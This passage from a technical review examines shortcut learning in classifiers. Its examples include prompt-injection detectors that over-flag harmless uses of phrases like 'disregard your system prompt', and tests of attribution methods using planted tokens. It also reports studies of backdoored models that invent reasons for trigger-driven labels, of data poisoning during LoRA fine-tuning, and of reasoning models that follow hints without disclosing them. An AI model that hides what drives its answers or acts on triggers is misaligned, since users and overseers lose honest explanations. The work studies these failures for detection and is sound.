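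A security analyst would find the terms on this list plausible as signs of an attack. Shire and Kim then looked for the same terms in 872 difficult harmless prompts, which they had selected from three public collections because they discussed security, instructions or the behaviour of AI models. Terms for overriding instructions appeared in 198 of them (22.7%), and references to systems, tools or context in 342 (39.2%). The selection partly explains these shares, since prompts chosen because they discuss instructions are likely to contain the word. But the shares show that a company whose users discuss such subjects can expect these terms to appear often in harmless prompts.

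Two prompts about a legal research tool show the effect. The first was a question about why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" would be risky there, and the detector gave it a 0.717 probability of being an injection. The second was a request for help writing a system prompt that would resist attempts to hijack the tool's role, and it scored 0.850, although its author was trying to prevent attacks. In both prompts, "tool" refers to legal software, but a linear model gives the word the same weight whatever it means.

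Shire and Kim left the terms with the very highest weights off the list. These were common words such as "and", "the" and "you", and their weights may reflect how the researchers assembled the data. GPT-4o-mini had rewritten every harmless training prompt, while about half of the attacks kept their original wording, so a detector could learn to treat unedited text as suspicious. An analyst who reads only the security terms would miss this possibility. The shortcut can't explain everything, since one of the neural detectors flagged only 0.2% of medical texts from an outside collection.

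Shire and Kim document this mechanism only for the linear model and say they have not shown that their two neural detectors rely on the same words. The neural detectors did make similar mistakes. The better one, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, scored an F1 of 0.988 on held-out data but flagged 31.4% of the 872 prompts. Sentence structure also seems to matter, since DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of prompts containing constructions such as "act as a", compared with 24.7% of the others.

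### Retraining on harmless text that contains the cue

The word "ignore" can be evidence of an attack, so deleting it from every input would discard that evidence. Li and Liu tried to train their detector, InjecGuard, not to flag harmless text just because it contains the word. After a first round of training, they ran the detector on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences using random combinations of one to three flagged tokens, added these to the training data, and retrained the detector from scratch.

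This search improves on counting words because it finds cues the trained detector uses, including ones that would look odd to a person. It would catch detector A from the earlier example, which flags text for the word "ignore" alone. But it can miss combinations of words and can't find cues such as position or layout.

False alarms on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, while the share of attacks caught rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%. Continuing to train the existing detector, instead of starting again, only reduced false alarms to 31.9%. The amount of added text also mattered:

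| Harmless sentences generated | False alarms, NotInject | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25.4% | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| 2,000 | 7.4% | 71.1% |

With more harmless examples of the trigger words, the detector relied on them less and missed more attacks, as one would expect if the words are a partly valid cue. Li and Liu named the method "Mitigating Over-defense for Free", which fits the result for 1,000 sentences but not the one for 2,000. The advertised gain of 30.8% over the best open competitor is relative. Average accuracy over the three kinds of test rose from 63.8% to 83.5%, or about 20 points.

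A bigger doubt is that the detector may partly have learned to recognise the style of the test sentences as harmless, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the NotInject sentences and the retraining sentences from the same prompt. On difficult harmless texts from another benchmark, retraining reduced the false alarm rate only from 12.1% to 8.9%.

Shire and Kim's results make this doubt more serious. They added 419 harmless prompts full of security language to the training data. DeBERTa's false positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on test prompts they wrote to be difficult, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the 872 prompts from public collections. Varying the number of added prompts between 100 and 419 made no consistent difference. The detector had evidently learned what the researchers' own harmless prompts look like, but hardly anything about harmless uses of "disregard" in general. Adding prompts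 from the public collections might work better, but Shire and Kim did not try it.

*CAPTURE* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) trained detectors for three applications, such as a film assistant, using harmless prompts from each application that contained NotInject's trigger words. The false-alarm rate was between 0% and 2.1% on new prompts of the same kind but 21% on NotInject itself, where InjecGuard's rate was 12.7%.

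Some newer classifiers raise few false alarms on NotInject. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the general safety model Qwen3Guard flagged five of the 339 sentences and LLaDA-Guard flagged none. Such scores are no longer a good guide to false alarms elsewhere. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran 15 detectors on the harmless output of tools that AI agents use, such as calendars and banking software. PIGuard (formerly InjecGuard) flagged 29.5% of these outputs in one benchmark. It gave the confirmation "Password updated." the maximum score of 1.00, though the message contains no obvious trigger word.

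Formatting caused some of the false positives. When Liu removed the field names from a related set of tool outputs and left only the values, PIGuard's false positive rate dropped from 20.0% to 6.7%. Retraining on harmless sentences had reduced the detector's reliance on trigger words but not its reliance on formatting, which a test made of sentences could not reveal.

### When "ignore" is evidence

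The first section of this reference gave a sign of a spurious correlation: the probability of the label given the cue differs between training and use. For prompt injection, that sign appears for almost every cue, because attacks make up about half of a typical training set and a tiny share of real traffic. It helps to separate how common attacks are from how much the word tells us:

$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid c)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid c)}=\frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{harmless})}\times\frac{P(c\mid\text{attack})}{P(c\mid\text{harmless})}$$

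The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose "ignore" appears in 20% of attacks in every setting, but its frequency in harmless text varies by setting. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Setting | Share of attacks | Harmless texts with "ignore" | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a text with "ignore" is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1 in 2 | 0.5% | 40 | 98% |
| General chat | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 40 | 3.8% |
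| Programmers' help desk | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 4 | 0.4% |
| Product names in a shop | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 200 | 17% |

In general chat, the word "ignore" is as informative as it was in training. The detector is overconfident only because attacks are rarer, and its developer can correct for that by raising the threshold. At the help desk, "ignore" is weaker evidence of an attack than it was in training, and a higher threshold would also suppress alarms based on better evidence. The detector's reliance on the word is a shortcut there, even though messages containing it are still more likely to be attacks than those without it.

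A suspicious phrase can even be evidence against an attack. Shire and Kim also tested a simple list of suspicious phrases and patterns. In their ordinary test data, the list matched 3.5% of the attacks and none of the harmless prompts, so a match was excellent evidence of an attack. But it also matched 22.9% of their full set of difficult harmless prompts. On a service whose users send prompts like these, a match would lower the odds of an attack by a factor of about 6.5, if the attacks resemble those in the test data.

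Their threshold experiments fit this account. No threshold brought any of the three trained detectors below 10% false alarms on the 872 prompts while keeping F1 at 0.95 or more. DeBERTa scored about a third of all the difficult harmless prompts at 0.9 or higher, so these were not borderline cases.

Whether to block a message also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Blocking makes sense if the odds of an attack exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a missed attack. In the invented example, blocking every chat message with "ignore" makes sense only if a missed attack is at least 25 times as harmful as a false alarm. The ratio is 250 for the help desk and 5 for product names. A missed attack might be 25 times as harmful for an agent that can transfer money, but probably not for a chatbot that can only talk.

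False alarms add up quickly in agents, because one task may involve several tool outputs and blocking any one of them can stop the task. Liu found that PIGuard would have stopped 59.8% of the harmless tasks. False alarms can also far outnumber real ones when attacks are rare. Shire and Kim calculated that 89% of DeBERTa's alarms are correct if one message in ten is an attack, but only 7% are if one in a thousand is. They used the false positive rate on ordinary harmless text. With the rate from the 872 prompts, only about 0.3% of alarms would be correct at one attack per thousand messages.

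Developers seldom know the likelihood ratios in advance, but they can check whether a cue depends on one source of data. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained linear detectors on the internal features of language models, using 18 datasets, then left out one dataset at a time and retrained. For each feature $j$ with weight $w_j$, the score

$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

is the smallest share of the weight that remains when some dataset $i$ is missing. In one model, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features lost at least half their weight this way. Six of the 14 had separated attacks from harmless text well across the whole collection, so counting labels would not have exposed them. Fomin proposes multiplying each feature's attribution score by $r_j$, which changed the 20 top-ranked features for 98% of prompts. Nobody has yet tested whether people judge detectors better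 with the new rankings.

Even a well-estimated ratio can't classify every text correctly, because the label sometimes depends on something outside the input, as it does with the C function `greet`. A user who tells a chatbot to ignore the previous instructions and start the letter again is changing their mind, but the same sentence in a stranger's email is probably an attack. Sheltron, one of the detectors in Liu's study, accepts a marker for where a text came from. When Liu marked harmless tool outputs as tool results instead of "other", Sheltron's false positive rate fell from 28.6% to 10.6% on one benchmark and from 85.6% to 4.4% on another.

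## Testing explanation methods with planted shortcuts

In most of the cases so far, nobody knew for certain what the classifier relied on, so nobody could check whether an explanation was right. Explanation methods can also disagree. When Bastings and colleagues explained one prediction about a film review, the name "eastwood" ranked first among the tokens by gradient length and last by gradient times input. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on actors' names wouldn't know which ranking to believe.

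Researchers can get around this by planting a shortcut themselves. They add a cue that decides the label to some of the training data, confirm that the trained classifier uses it, and check whether an explanation ranks it first. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) tested three kinds of explanation this way, mostly on images, and found several faults. Bastings and colleagues built a version of the test for text.

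### Three rules for made-up tokens

They started with three collections of texts, each with two classes. SST2 contains sentences from film reviews, with an average of 20 tokens. IMDB contains reviews about ten times as long. Toxicity contains Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. The researchers made each collection 20% larger by drawing real texts at random, inserting made-up tokens and setting the labels by one of three rules:

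- **Single token:** `#0` puts a text in class 0 and `#1` puts it in class 1.
- **Token in context:** `#0` and `#1` decide the label only if a third special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and whichever comes first decides the label.

In a blog post about the work, the ordered pair is `zeroa` and `onea`. The text "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets the negative label, 0. Without `onea`, it keeps its original positive label. For the two rules that need more than one token, the researchers also inserted single special tokens into ordinary training texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone would not predict the label.

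They trained two classifiers of the same design, one on the mixed data and one on the original data, and tested both on new texts that all contained the cue. The first scored between 99.7% and 100%, and the second scored 50%, the same as guessing. The second classifier's score shows that the rest of the text did not predict the label, so the first classifier's high score could not have come from there.

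Planting the cue lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so a developer who looked only at the usual test score would have noticed almost nothing.

### Precision and mean rank

Bastings and colleagues used two measures. Precision is the share of the planted tokens that appear at the top of the ranking. For a text $x$ with $k$ planted tokens $G(x)$, and with $T_r(x)$ for the $r$ highest-ranked tokens, it is

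$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{|T_k(x)\cap G(x)|}{k},$$

averaged over the set $D$ of test texts. Mean rank is the average depth to which a reader must go to find all the planted tokens:

$$\text{mean rank}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\min\{r: G(x)\subseteq T_r(x)\}.$$

If a ranking begins `onea`, "charming", "fun", `zeroa`, its precision is 0.5, because only one of the top two tokens is planted, and its rank is 4. A random ranking of a 22-token text with two planted tokens has an expected precision of 0.09.

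The researchers tested two kinds of classifier, BERT and an LSTM. BERT is a language model that processes all the tokens of a text together. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text one token at a time, updating a memory with each one. This table shows the range of precision across the three collections, with good settings for each method.

| Classifier | Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
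|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| BERT | Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| LSTM | Gradient length | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| LSTM | Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.80–0.95 |
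| LSTM | LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |

Gradient length, one of the simplest methods, was nearly perfect on BERT, but on the LSTM it usually found only about half of a two-token cue. Gradient times input had perfect precision for single tokens on the LSTM but did poorly throughout on BERT. Bastings and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that gradients are less noisy in BERT because it has connections that carry each layer's input forward unchanged.

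A method that finds single-token shortcuts also won't necessarily find shortcuts that depend on a pair of tokens. LIME found nearly every single-token cue in BERT, but its precision fell to 0.59 for the token in context on Toxicity. A method that scores tokens separately has to split the credit for a pair between its two tokens somehow, as with `payment` and `scr` in the toy network.

### Settings that decide the outcome

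The choice of settings mattered as much as the choice of method. For BERT, the table shows results using the length of the gradient. Averaging the gradient's components instead gave a precision between 0.34 and 0.46. Averaging lets positive and negative components cancel, so a vector with the components 3 and −3 has a length of 4.2 and an average of zero. With averaging, readers of the Toxicity explanations would have had to check 70 or more tokens on average to find both tokens of a two-token cue, compared with two with gradient length.

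The results of integrated gradients depended heavily on the baseline, as in the toy example. For single-token shortcuts in IMDB reviews, its precision on BERT was 0.99 with the mask token, which BERT's original training used to hide words, and 0.28 with the padding token, which fills out short inputs. With the mask token, precision fell to 0.80 when the method explained the model's confidence instead of the score before the sigmoid. Using ten times as many steps along the line from the baseline to the input made little difference.

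LIME was less precise when it used too few altered copies of each text. For ordered pairs in IMDB reviews, its precision on BERT was 0.44 with 100 copies per text, 0.70 with 1,000 and 0.71 with 3,000. Precision also depended on the token that replaced the deleted words. For the token in context on SST2, it was 0.88 with BERT's token for unknown words and 0.62 with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues point out that the mask token did not appear in the data used to fine-tune BERT as a classifier, so its predictions on those copies may have been erratic.

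*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) states this as a general condition that a faithful explanation must predict how edits to the input change the model's output. The edits must also be of a kind found in the training data. Methods that delete words often fail this standard because they produce text unlike any in the training data.

Bastings and colleagues recommend gradient length for checking whether a BERT classifier relies on a simple combination of tokens. They acknowledge that this advice is narrow, since they ran each experiment once, on English texts with two classes, and expect different results with other models or cues. Gradient length also has no sign, so it can show that a token matters but not which class it favours.

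### Blaming a cue the model ignores

A method that always put the oddest token first would score perfectly on the precision test, whatever the classifier did. This is a realistic worry, since *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) reports that attribution methods can favour certain words or positions even on artificial sequences of periods and commas. These preferences varied with the method, the type of model and the random seed used in training.

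Adebayo and colleagues measured false alarms directly, but in images. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in photos of dogs. They measured how often adding a signal to an image changed the prediction to the class the signal had marked in training. They classed a model as reliant on the signal if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

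With both kinds of model in hand, they made several comparisons:

- **Known signal:** how closely does the reliant model's explanation match an ideal one that highlights only the tag?
- **False alarm:** how closely does the normal model's explanation of the same image match that ideal?
- **Unknown signal:** how similar are the two models' explanations of images without the tag?

The scores measure visual similarity. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2–0.4 as weak, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that passes only positive signals backwards.

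| Images with the tag planted | Method | Known signal | False alarm | Unknown signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Hands | Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Hands | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Dogs | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Dogs | Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Dogs | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

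The known-signal scores are less encouraging when read alongside the false-alarm scores. For dogs, the gradient highlighted the tag slightly more when the model ignored it than when the model relied on it. Guided backpropagation had the best known-signal scores but also the most false alarms. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

The last column is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown signal, but by their own rule of thumb, scores around 0.37 mean that the two models' explanations differed a good deal. Their conclusion still holds in practice because a developer normally has only one model, and an explanation of an image without a tag can't highlight the tag.

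The researchers also tested concept activation, which uses a list of concepts chosen in advance. It detected the tag and the stripes when these were on the list, and it did not flag them in normal models. When the planted signal was left off the list, the results for the other concepts were similar for normal models and models with the shortcut.

The similarity scores don't carry over to text, because a word isn't a block of sharp edges like a tag in an X-ray. Unknown cues are a problem in text too, since an analyst who reads explanations only for scripts without "payload" in their names will never see the word highlighted. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise users to generate explanations for inputs that contain the suspected signal, for the class it is supposed to favour. The blur also has counterparts in text, such as the position of the second question in a prompt.

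Researchers who test text classifiers could measure false alarms with little extra work. Bastings and colleagues had already trained a second classifier on data without the cue. Explaining its predictions on the planted texts would show which methods highlight `zeroa` even when the classifier hasn't learned it as a shortcut.

### Actor names in film reviews

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) objected that planted tokens are usually too extreme and used actors' names instead. A name is a plausible cue because some actors tend to appear in better films. The researchers chose one actor to mark positive reviews and another to mark negative ones, swapped these names into a small number of IMDB reviews, and trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to classify the reviews.

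The names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews, or 72 reviews, yet they changed many predictions:

| Accuracy on | "Good" actor | Original actor | "Bad" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative reviews | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

When actors' names appeared in 1% of the reviews, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name. Even when names appeared in only 0.1% of the reviews and the correlation was imperfect, with 80% of each actor's reviews in the matching class, a misleading name lowered accuracy by four points.

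Eshuijs and colleagues then compared each explanation's score for the "bad" actor's name with its score for a random name in the same review, so that a method couldn't do well just by highlighting every name. LIME and their own method, head-based token attribution, both separated the two kinds of name better than integrated gradients did.

The new method uses attention heads, the parts of a language model that copy information from one token to another. It finds the heads that push the prediction towards a label and gives token $i$ the score

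$$s_i=\sum_h a_{h,i}\,\ell_{h,i},$$

where $a_{h,i}$ is the attention that head $h$ pays to the token and $\ell_{h,i}$ is how strongly the information copied from it favours one label. It separated the names about as well as LIME on one measure and better on another, and it needed one run of the model where LIME needed 3,000. Switching off the selected heads cut the average loss from misleading names from 30 points to 6, so the heads really did carry most of the shortcut.

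This is good evidence for one kind of cue in one small model. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that the method might mislead when a model uses the whole sentence instead of a shortcut. Information about the sentence may then collect at the final full stop, and the method would attribute the prediction to that full stop.

### One date in a fine-tuned model

Later language models are just as easy to mislead. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) planted tokens while fine-tuning models with LoRA, a method that takes little compute and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. For a weight matrix $W$, LoRA trains two thin matrices $A$ and $B$ and uses $W+BA$. The width of these matrices, called the rank, limits how much training can change the model.

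In the simplest test, the researchers inserted one date at a random place in every training example of one class. They then put such a date in all 25,000 test examples. When dates had marked class 0 in training, the model assigned 98.7% of the test examples to class 0. When dates had marked class 1, it assigned 98.0% to class 1. This result is less surprising given that dates from the planted set appeared in every training example of one class and none of the other, so the model could separate the classes by those dates alone.

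In a harder test, half the examples in one class contained planted tokens amounting to 10% of their length. Mateos Salles and colleagues measured how much better each model scored on test data with the same planted tokens than on clean data. For the smallest model on film reviews, the gap was 20.1 points at rank 1 and 7.0 at rank 64. For Llama 3 8B, it was below one point at every rank. They concluded that a higher rank makes models more robust to heavy planting, although it had made them more vulnerable to a single token.

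The gap is a poor measure of reliance, however. A model that classifies 96% of clean reviews correctly can gain at most four percentage points from a cue, even if its answers depend entirely on that cue. A higher rank may shrink the gap by improving accuracy on clean reviews. Putting misleading tokens in the test data, as in the first experiment, would show how strongly they control the model's answers. Even by this measure, size alone did not prevent reliance on the cue, since a model with 24 billion parameters had a gap of 12.3 points.

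They also propose a warning sign that requires no knowledge of the cue. If a model fixes on one token, its attention should be concentrated there, which lowers the entropy

$$H=-\sum_i a_i\log_2 a_i$$

of the attention weights $a_i$. In their example, a review with planted dates had an entropy of about 6.90 and one without had about 7.60. They suggest investigating a dataset if one class's entropy is consistently below 95% of the other's, as it was in all their tests with planted tokens.

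The rule could easily raise false alarms, because entropy also depends on text length. Attention spread evenly over 194 tokens has an entropy of 7.6, while attention spread evenly over 149 tokens has an entropy of 7.2, or 95% as much. A class whose texts are about a quarter shorter could therefore trigger the warning without any shortcut. A class with a few strong, legitimate words could also trigger it. The rule might also miss a dataset in which each class has its own planted cue, since entropy would fall in both classes.

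They also tried to clean the data by asking language models to paraphrase the texts, which removed stray markup and exclamation marks but often kept dates and names. In one test, paraphrasing reduced the manipulation's success rate from 50.1% to 18.8%. But when "Amazon" was one of the planted words, a paraphrasing model kept the planted words in about 80% of cases, and the manipulation succeeded 85% of the time. Paraphrasing preserves whatever seems to belong to the meaning of a text, so it keeps the same sort of cue that a human reader would accept.

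### Models that explain themselves

Attribution scores are harder to use with large language models. Sarpong and Commey call applying them to these models largely an open problem, partly because a model can give different answers to the same input and it is unclear whether to score pieces of words, whole words or documents. They recommend planting shortcuts to test language classifiers, since many misleading cues in text are words or templates that researchers can insert and verify.

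When no cues have been planted, researchers often compare explanation methods by removing tokens according to their scores and checking how the model's output changes. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) found that one such test can be unfair, because methods with different average scores keep different amounts of the text, and proposed making every method keep the same expected amount.

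Planted cues can also test the explanations that language models write for their own answers. In *When Backdoors Speak*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to give a chosen label whenever a trigger appeared, then had it complete a sentence explaining the label. About 17% of the explanations named the trigger, while others gave a made-up reason. For a review that called a film "unflinchingly bleak and desperate", one explanation attributed the positive label to the word "unflinchingly", and another described the film as thought-provoking.

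Many of these false reasons weren't very convincing. GPT-4o rated the explanations for relevance on a scale from 1 to 5. Those for film reviews with a trigger word averaged 2.0, compared with 4.5 for reviews without one. But the sentence the model had to complete already contained the wrong label. An untampered model would also struggle to explain why a negative review is positive, so the low ratings may reflect the wrong label more than the trigger.

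*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) put the cue in the question instead of the training data. It tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. In 69.7% of these cases, another language model judged that the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models.

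| Hint | Reasoning that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The models acknowledged improper hints more often than they acknowledged a professor's opinion, which would pass as an ordinary reason for an answer. The lowest figure is the least certain because only 650 of the 5,976 runs with that hint led to a changed answer, and some of those changes may have happened by chance, with no influence from the hint to acknowledge.

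These rates depend on the wording of the hints and on the judge. A different classifier put the overall rate at 82.6%. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found 74.8%, compared with 39% in an earlier study, and he thinks his more explicit hints are one reason. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 93% of the reasoning and in none of the answers, so a user who saw only the answers would have had no warning.

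Training can improve such explanations. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) rewarded two eight-billion-parameter models for disclosing what had influenced them. The models' scores on a test of whether explanations mention influential factors rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, and reached 0.69 on tasks left out of training.

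*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more optimistic about existing models. It used explanations to help other models predict how the explained model would answer related questions, and the best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But an explanation can improve these predictions and still omit a shortcut if the shortcut and sounder reasons would lead to the same answers on the related questions.

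### From `zeroa` to "payload"

All these tests measure whether an explanation reveals a cue. Most of the planted cues were obviously out of place, so any reader who sees `zeroa` at the top of the list will know that something is wrong. An explanation that ranks "payload" first, as in the earlier made-up example, scores equally well on precision, but it may reassure the reader.

Planted cues are also simpler than most real ones. In the tests by Bastings and colleagues, the rule decided the label every time, so the planted tokens belonged at the top of the ranking. A real classifier may combine a partial cue with sound evidence, and then the correct ranking is unknown. It may also have several cues that are each sufficient. The Sophos researchers' version of LIME could miss such cues, and a test with a single planted rule would not reveal this.

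Planted cues can also enter the data in different ways. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) criticises earlier work for treating them all as one kind. In some of its datasets the label determines the cue, and in others the cue and label are linked because the researchers keep only certain examples. The paper uses these datasets to evaluate a training method, but they could also show whether explanations work better for some kinds of cue than for others.

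To test whether readers recognise a plausible shortcut, researchers could plant "payload" in the file names of malicious scripts and train two detectors, one that relies on the word and one that ignores it. They could then show security analysts the explanations and ask which detector they would deploy. In the closest existing study, Adebayo and colleagues asked people to rate dog classifiers, but the planted signals had nothing to do with dogs.

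## Finding, testing and removing shortcuts that nobody knew about

Unlike researchers who plant a cue, a developer with an ordinary dataset doesn't know what to look for in the explanations and might have to read thousands of them before noticing a pattern. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021) proposed pooling the explanations and sorting the words automatically.

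### Pooling scores and comparing datasets

They started with BERT classifiers that labeled reviews as positive or negative. For each sentence, they recorded the attention weight of each word in the representation BERT used for its prediction, and multiplied it by the model's confidence. They then averaged each word's scores over all its occurrences and lowered the scores of rare words, which can rank at the top by chance.

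The resulting list mixes shortcuts with sound evidence. To separate them, Wang and colleagues ran the same classifier on a second collection and ranked the words by how much their scores differed. "Great" matters in reviews of both films and restaurants, but "Spielberg" matters only in reviews of films. This ranking also flags "delicious", which matters only for restaurants but is sound evidence there. In the last step, they therefore replaced each remaining word with synonyms and kept it as a suspected shortcut only if the classifier's accuracy changed noticeably.

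Three online workers then judged whether each word determined the sentiment of sentences containing it. The table shows the share of the top 50 words that they considered shortcuts after each step.

| Reviews | Pooled scores | After comparing datasets | After swapping synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films (SST2) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Restaurants and other businesses (Yelp) | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen products (Amazon) | 78% | 100% | 100% |

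The method assumes that a shortcut is a single word and that the developer has a second dataset in which the word doesn't matter. Two malware collections from the same scanning service could share a spurious correlation, which the method would then classify as genuine. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) raises the same objection about datasets labelled by the same procedure. The last step also assumes that the synonym fits the sentence. In one example, "keep bread I made fresh" became "keep loaf I made fresh", and the bad grammar may have affected the classifier's output.

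Masking the shortcuts during training and testing helped only a little. A classifier trained on kitchen reviews improved from 71.5% to 72.8% on film reviews. In another test, a classifier had to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, in data deliberately skewed by gender. The method ranked 9 of 12 gendered words among its top 50. Masking shortcuts during training cut the accuracy gap between men and women from 5.5 percentage points to 0.9, but mainly because accuracy for women fell from 99.5% to 92.4%.

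### A rule for negation

UNMASK also searches for cues automatically, but it writes each one as a rule that a computer can run. Ravuru and Srivastava tested it mainly on BERT and RoBERTa, because earlier work had established which shortcuts these two older models use. They trained both on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, each made up of a premise and a hypothesis. The classifier has to decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The workers who wrote the hypotheses often made a contradiction by negating the premise, so negation words predict that class.

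In the first stage, GPT-4o read 5,000 examples without their labels, in batches of 40, and proposed up to five surface patterns per batch, each with a one-line Python rule. The 125 batches produced 625 candidates, the maximum. One candidate was negation, and its rule returns true if the hypothesis contains any of 21 listed words, such as "not", "never" or "can't".

Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether each rule matched its description, and GPT-4o rewrote the rules that didn't. After faulty and duplicate rules were removed, 172 remained.

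The second stage ran these rules on all 5,000 examples and compared the results with the labels. The published figures imply that the negation rule matched 31.6% of the contradictions and about 14% of the other pairs. The odds ratio, which measures how strongly the cue and the class go together, is then

$$\frac{0.316/0.684}{0.14/0.86}\approx 2.8,$$

close to the published 2.86. A rule survived if its odds ratio was at least 1.5 and the link was statistically significant in 70% of the examples and again in the other 30%. The researchers also dropped rules that matched nearly all of a class or predicted it poorly, and kept the ten with the best combined scores.

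Replication rules out accidents of one sample, but a spurious correlation in the collection passes the test as easily as a sound one.

### Removing the word but keeping the contradiction

The third stage tests whether the trained model uses the cue. It begins with pairs that contain a negation but aren't contradictions. A model that relies on negation should misclassify these as contradictions more often than it misclassifies non-contradictory pairs without a negation. Both models showed this pattern for all ten cues.

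GPT-4o then rewrote pairs so that the rule no longer matched but the relation between the sentences stayed the same. A program checked that the cue was gone. Qwen3-32B, which didn't see the label, had to reach the same one from the new text. For each original $x_j$ and accepted edit $x'_j$, the researchers measured the change in the model's probability for the class linked to the cue, and averaged it:

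$$\overline{\Delta p}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl[p(y\mid x'_j)-p(y\mid x_j)\bigr]$$

They counted a cue as confirmed if the average fell by more than 3 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant. For negation, they tested edits of 421 pairs, and BERT's probability of contradiction fell by 7.9 points. Both models met the criteria in all three training runs.

The tests confirmed nine of the ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows six of the ten cues and their shifts, which appear to be for BERT.

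| Cue | Class | Odds ratio | Share of class with cue | Shift, points | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | 88.5% | −15.0 | yes | yes |
| Negation in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 31.6% | −7.9 | yes | yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | 9.1% | −11.1 | yes | yes |
| "There" or "is" in premise, "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | 4.2% | −6.8 | yes | no |
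| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | contradiction | 8.05 | 1.6% | −10.1 | yes | no |
| "Always" in premise, "never" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 1.0% | −7.4 | no | no |

Ravuru and Srivastava cite the last row as a case where a strong correlation in the data is not a shortcut in the model. But they had only 27 edited pairs, too few to tell, and the shift was larger than for two of the confirmed cues. There is better evidence that RoBERTa ignores the cue in the fourth row, because its average hardly moved over 78 pairs.

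An edit can be accepted even when the cue remains. In the paper's worked example, the original hypothesis is that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form because no one knows the style. In the accepted edit, the temples "cannot" take that form because the style is unknown. The program reported that the negation was gone because the rule's word list includes "can't" and "not" but omits "cannot". The rule also misses "nobody" and "No" with a capital letter. The measured shift applies to the listed words and may understate how much BERT depends on negation.

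### Sentiment words, insults and identity words

UNMASK selected ten cues from each of two film review collections, SST2 and IMDB. All were words or phrases of praise or criticism, such as "superb" and "terrible". Thirteen of the twenty had enough examples for the editing test, which confirmed none. The average shift was 0.3 points on SST2 and 0.7 on IMDB. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the right result because sentiment words express the label itself.

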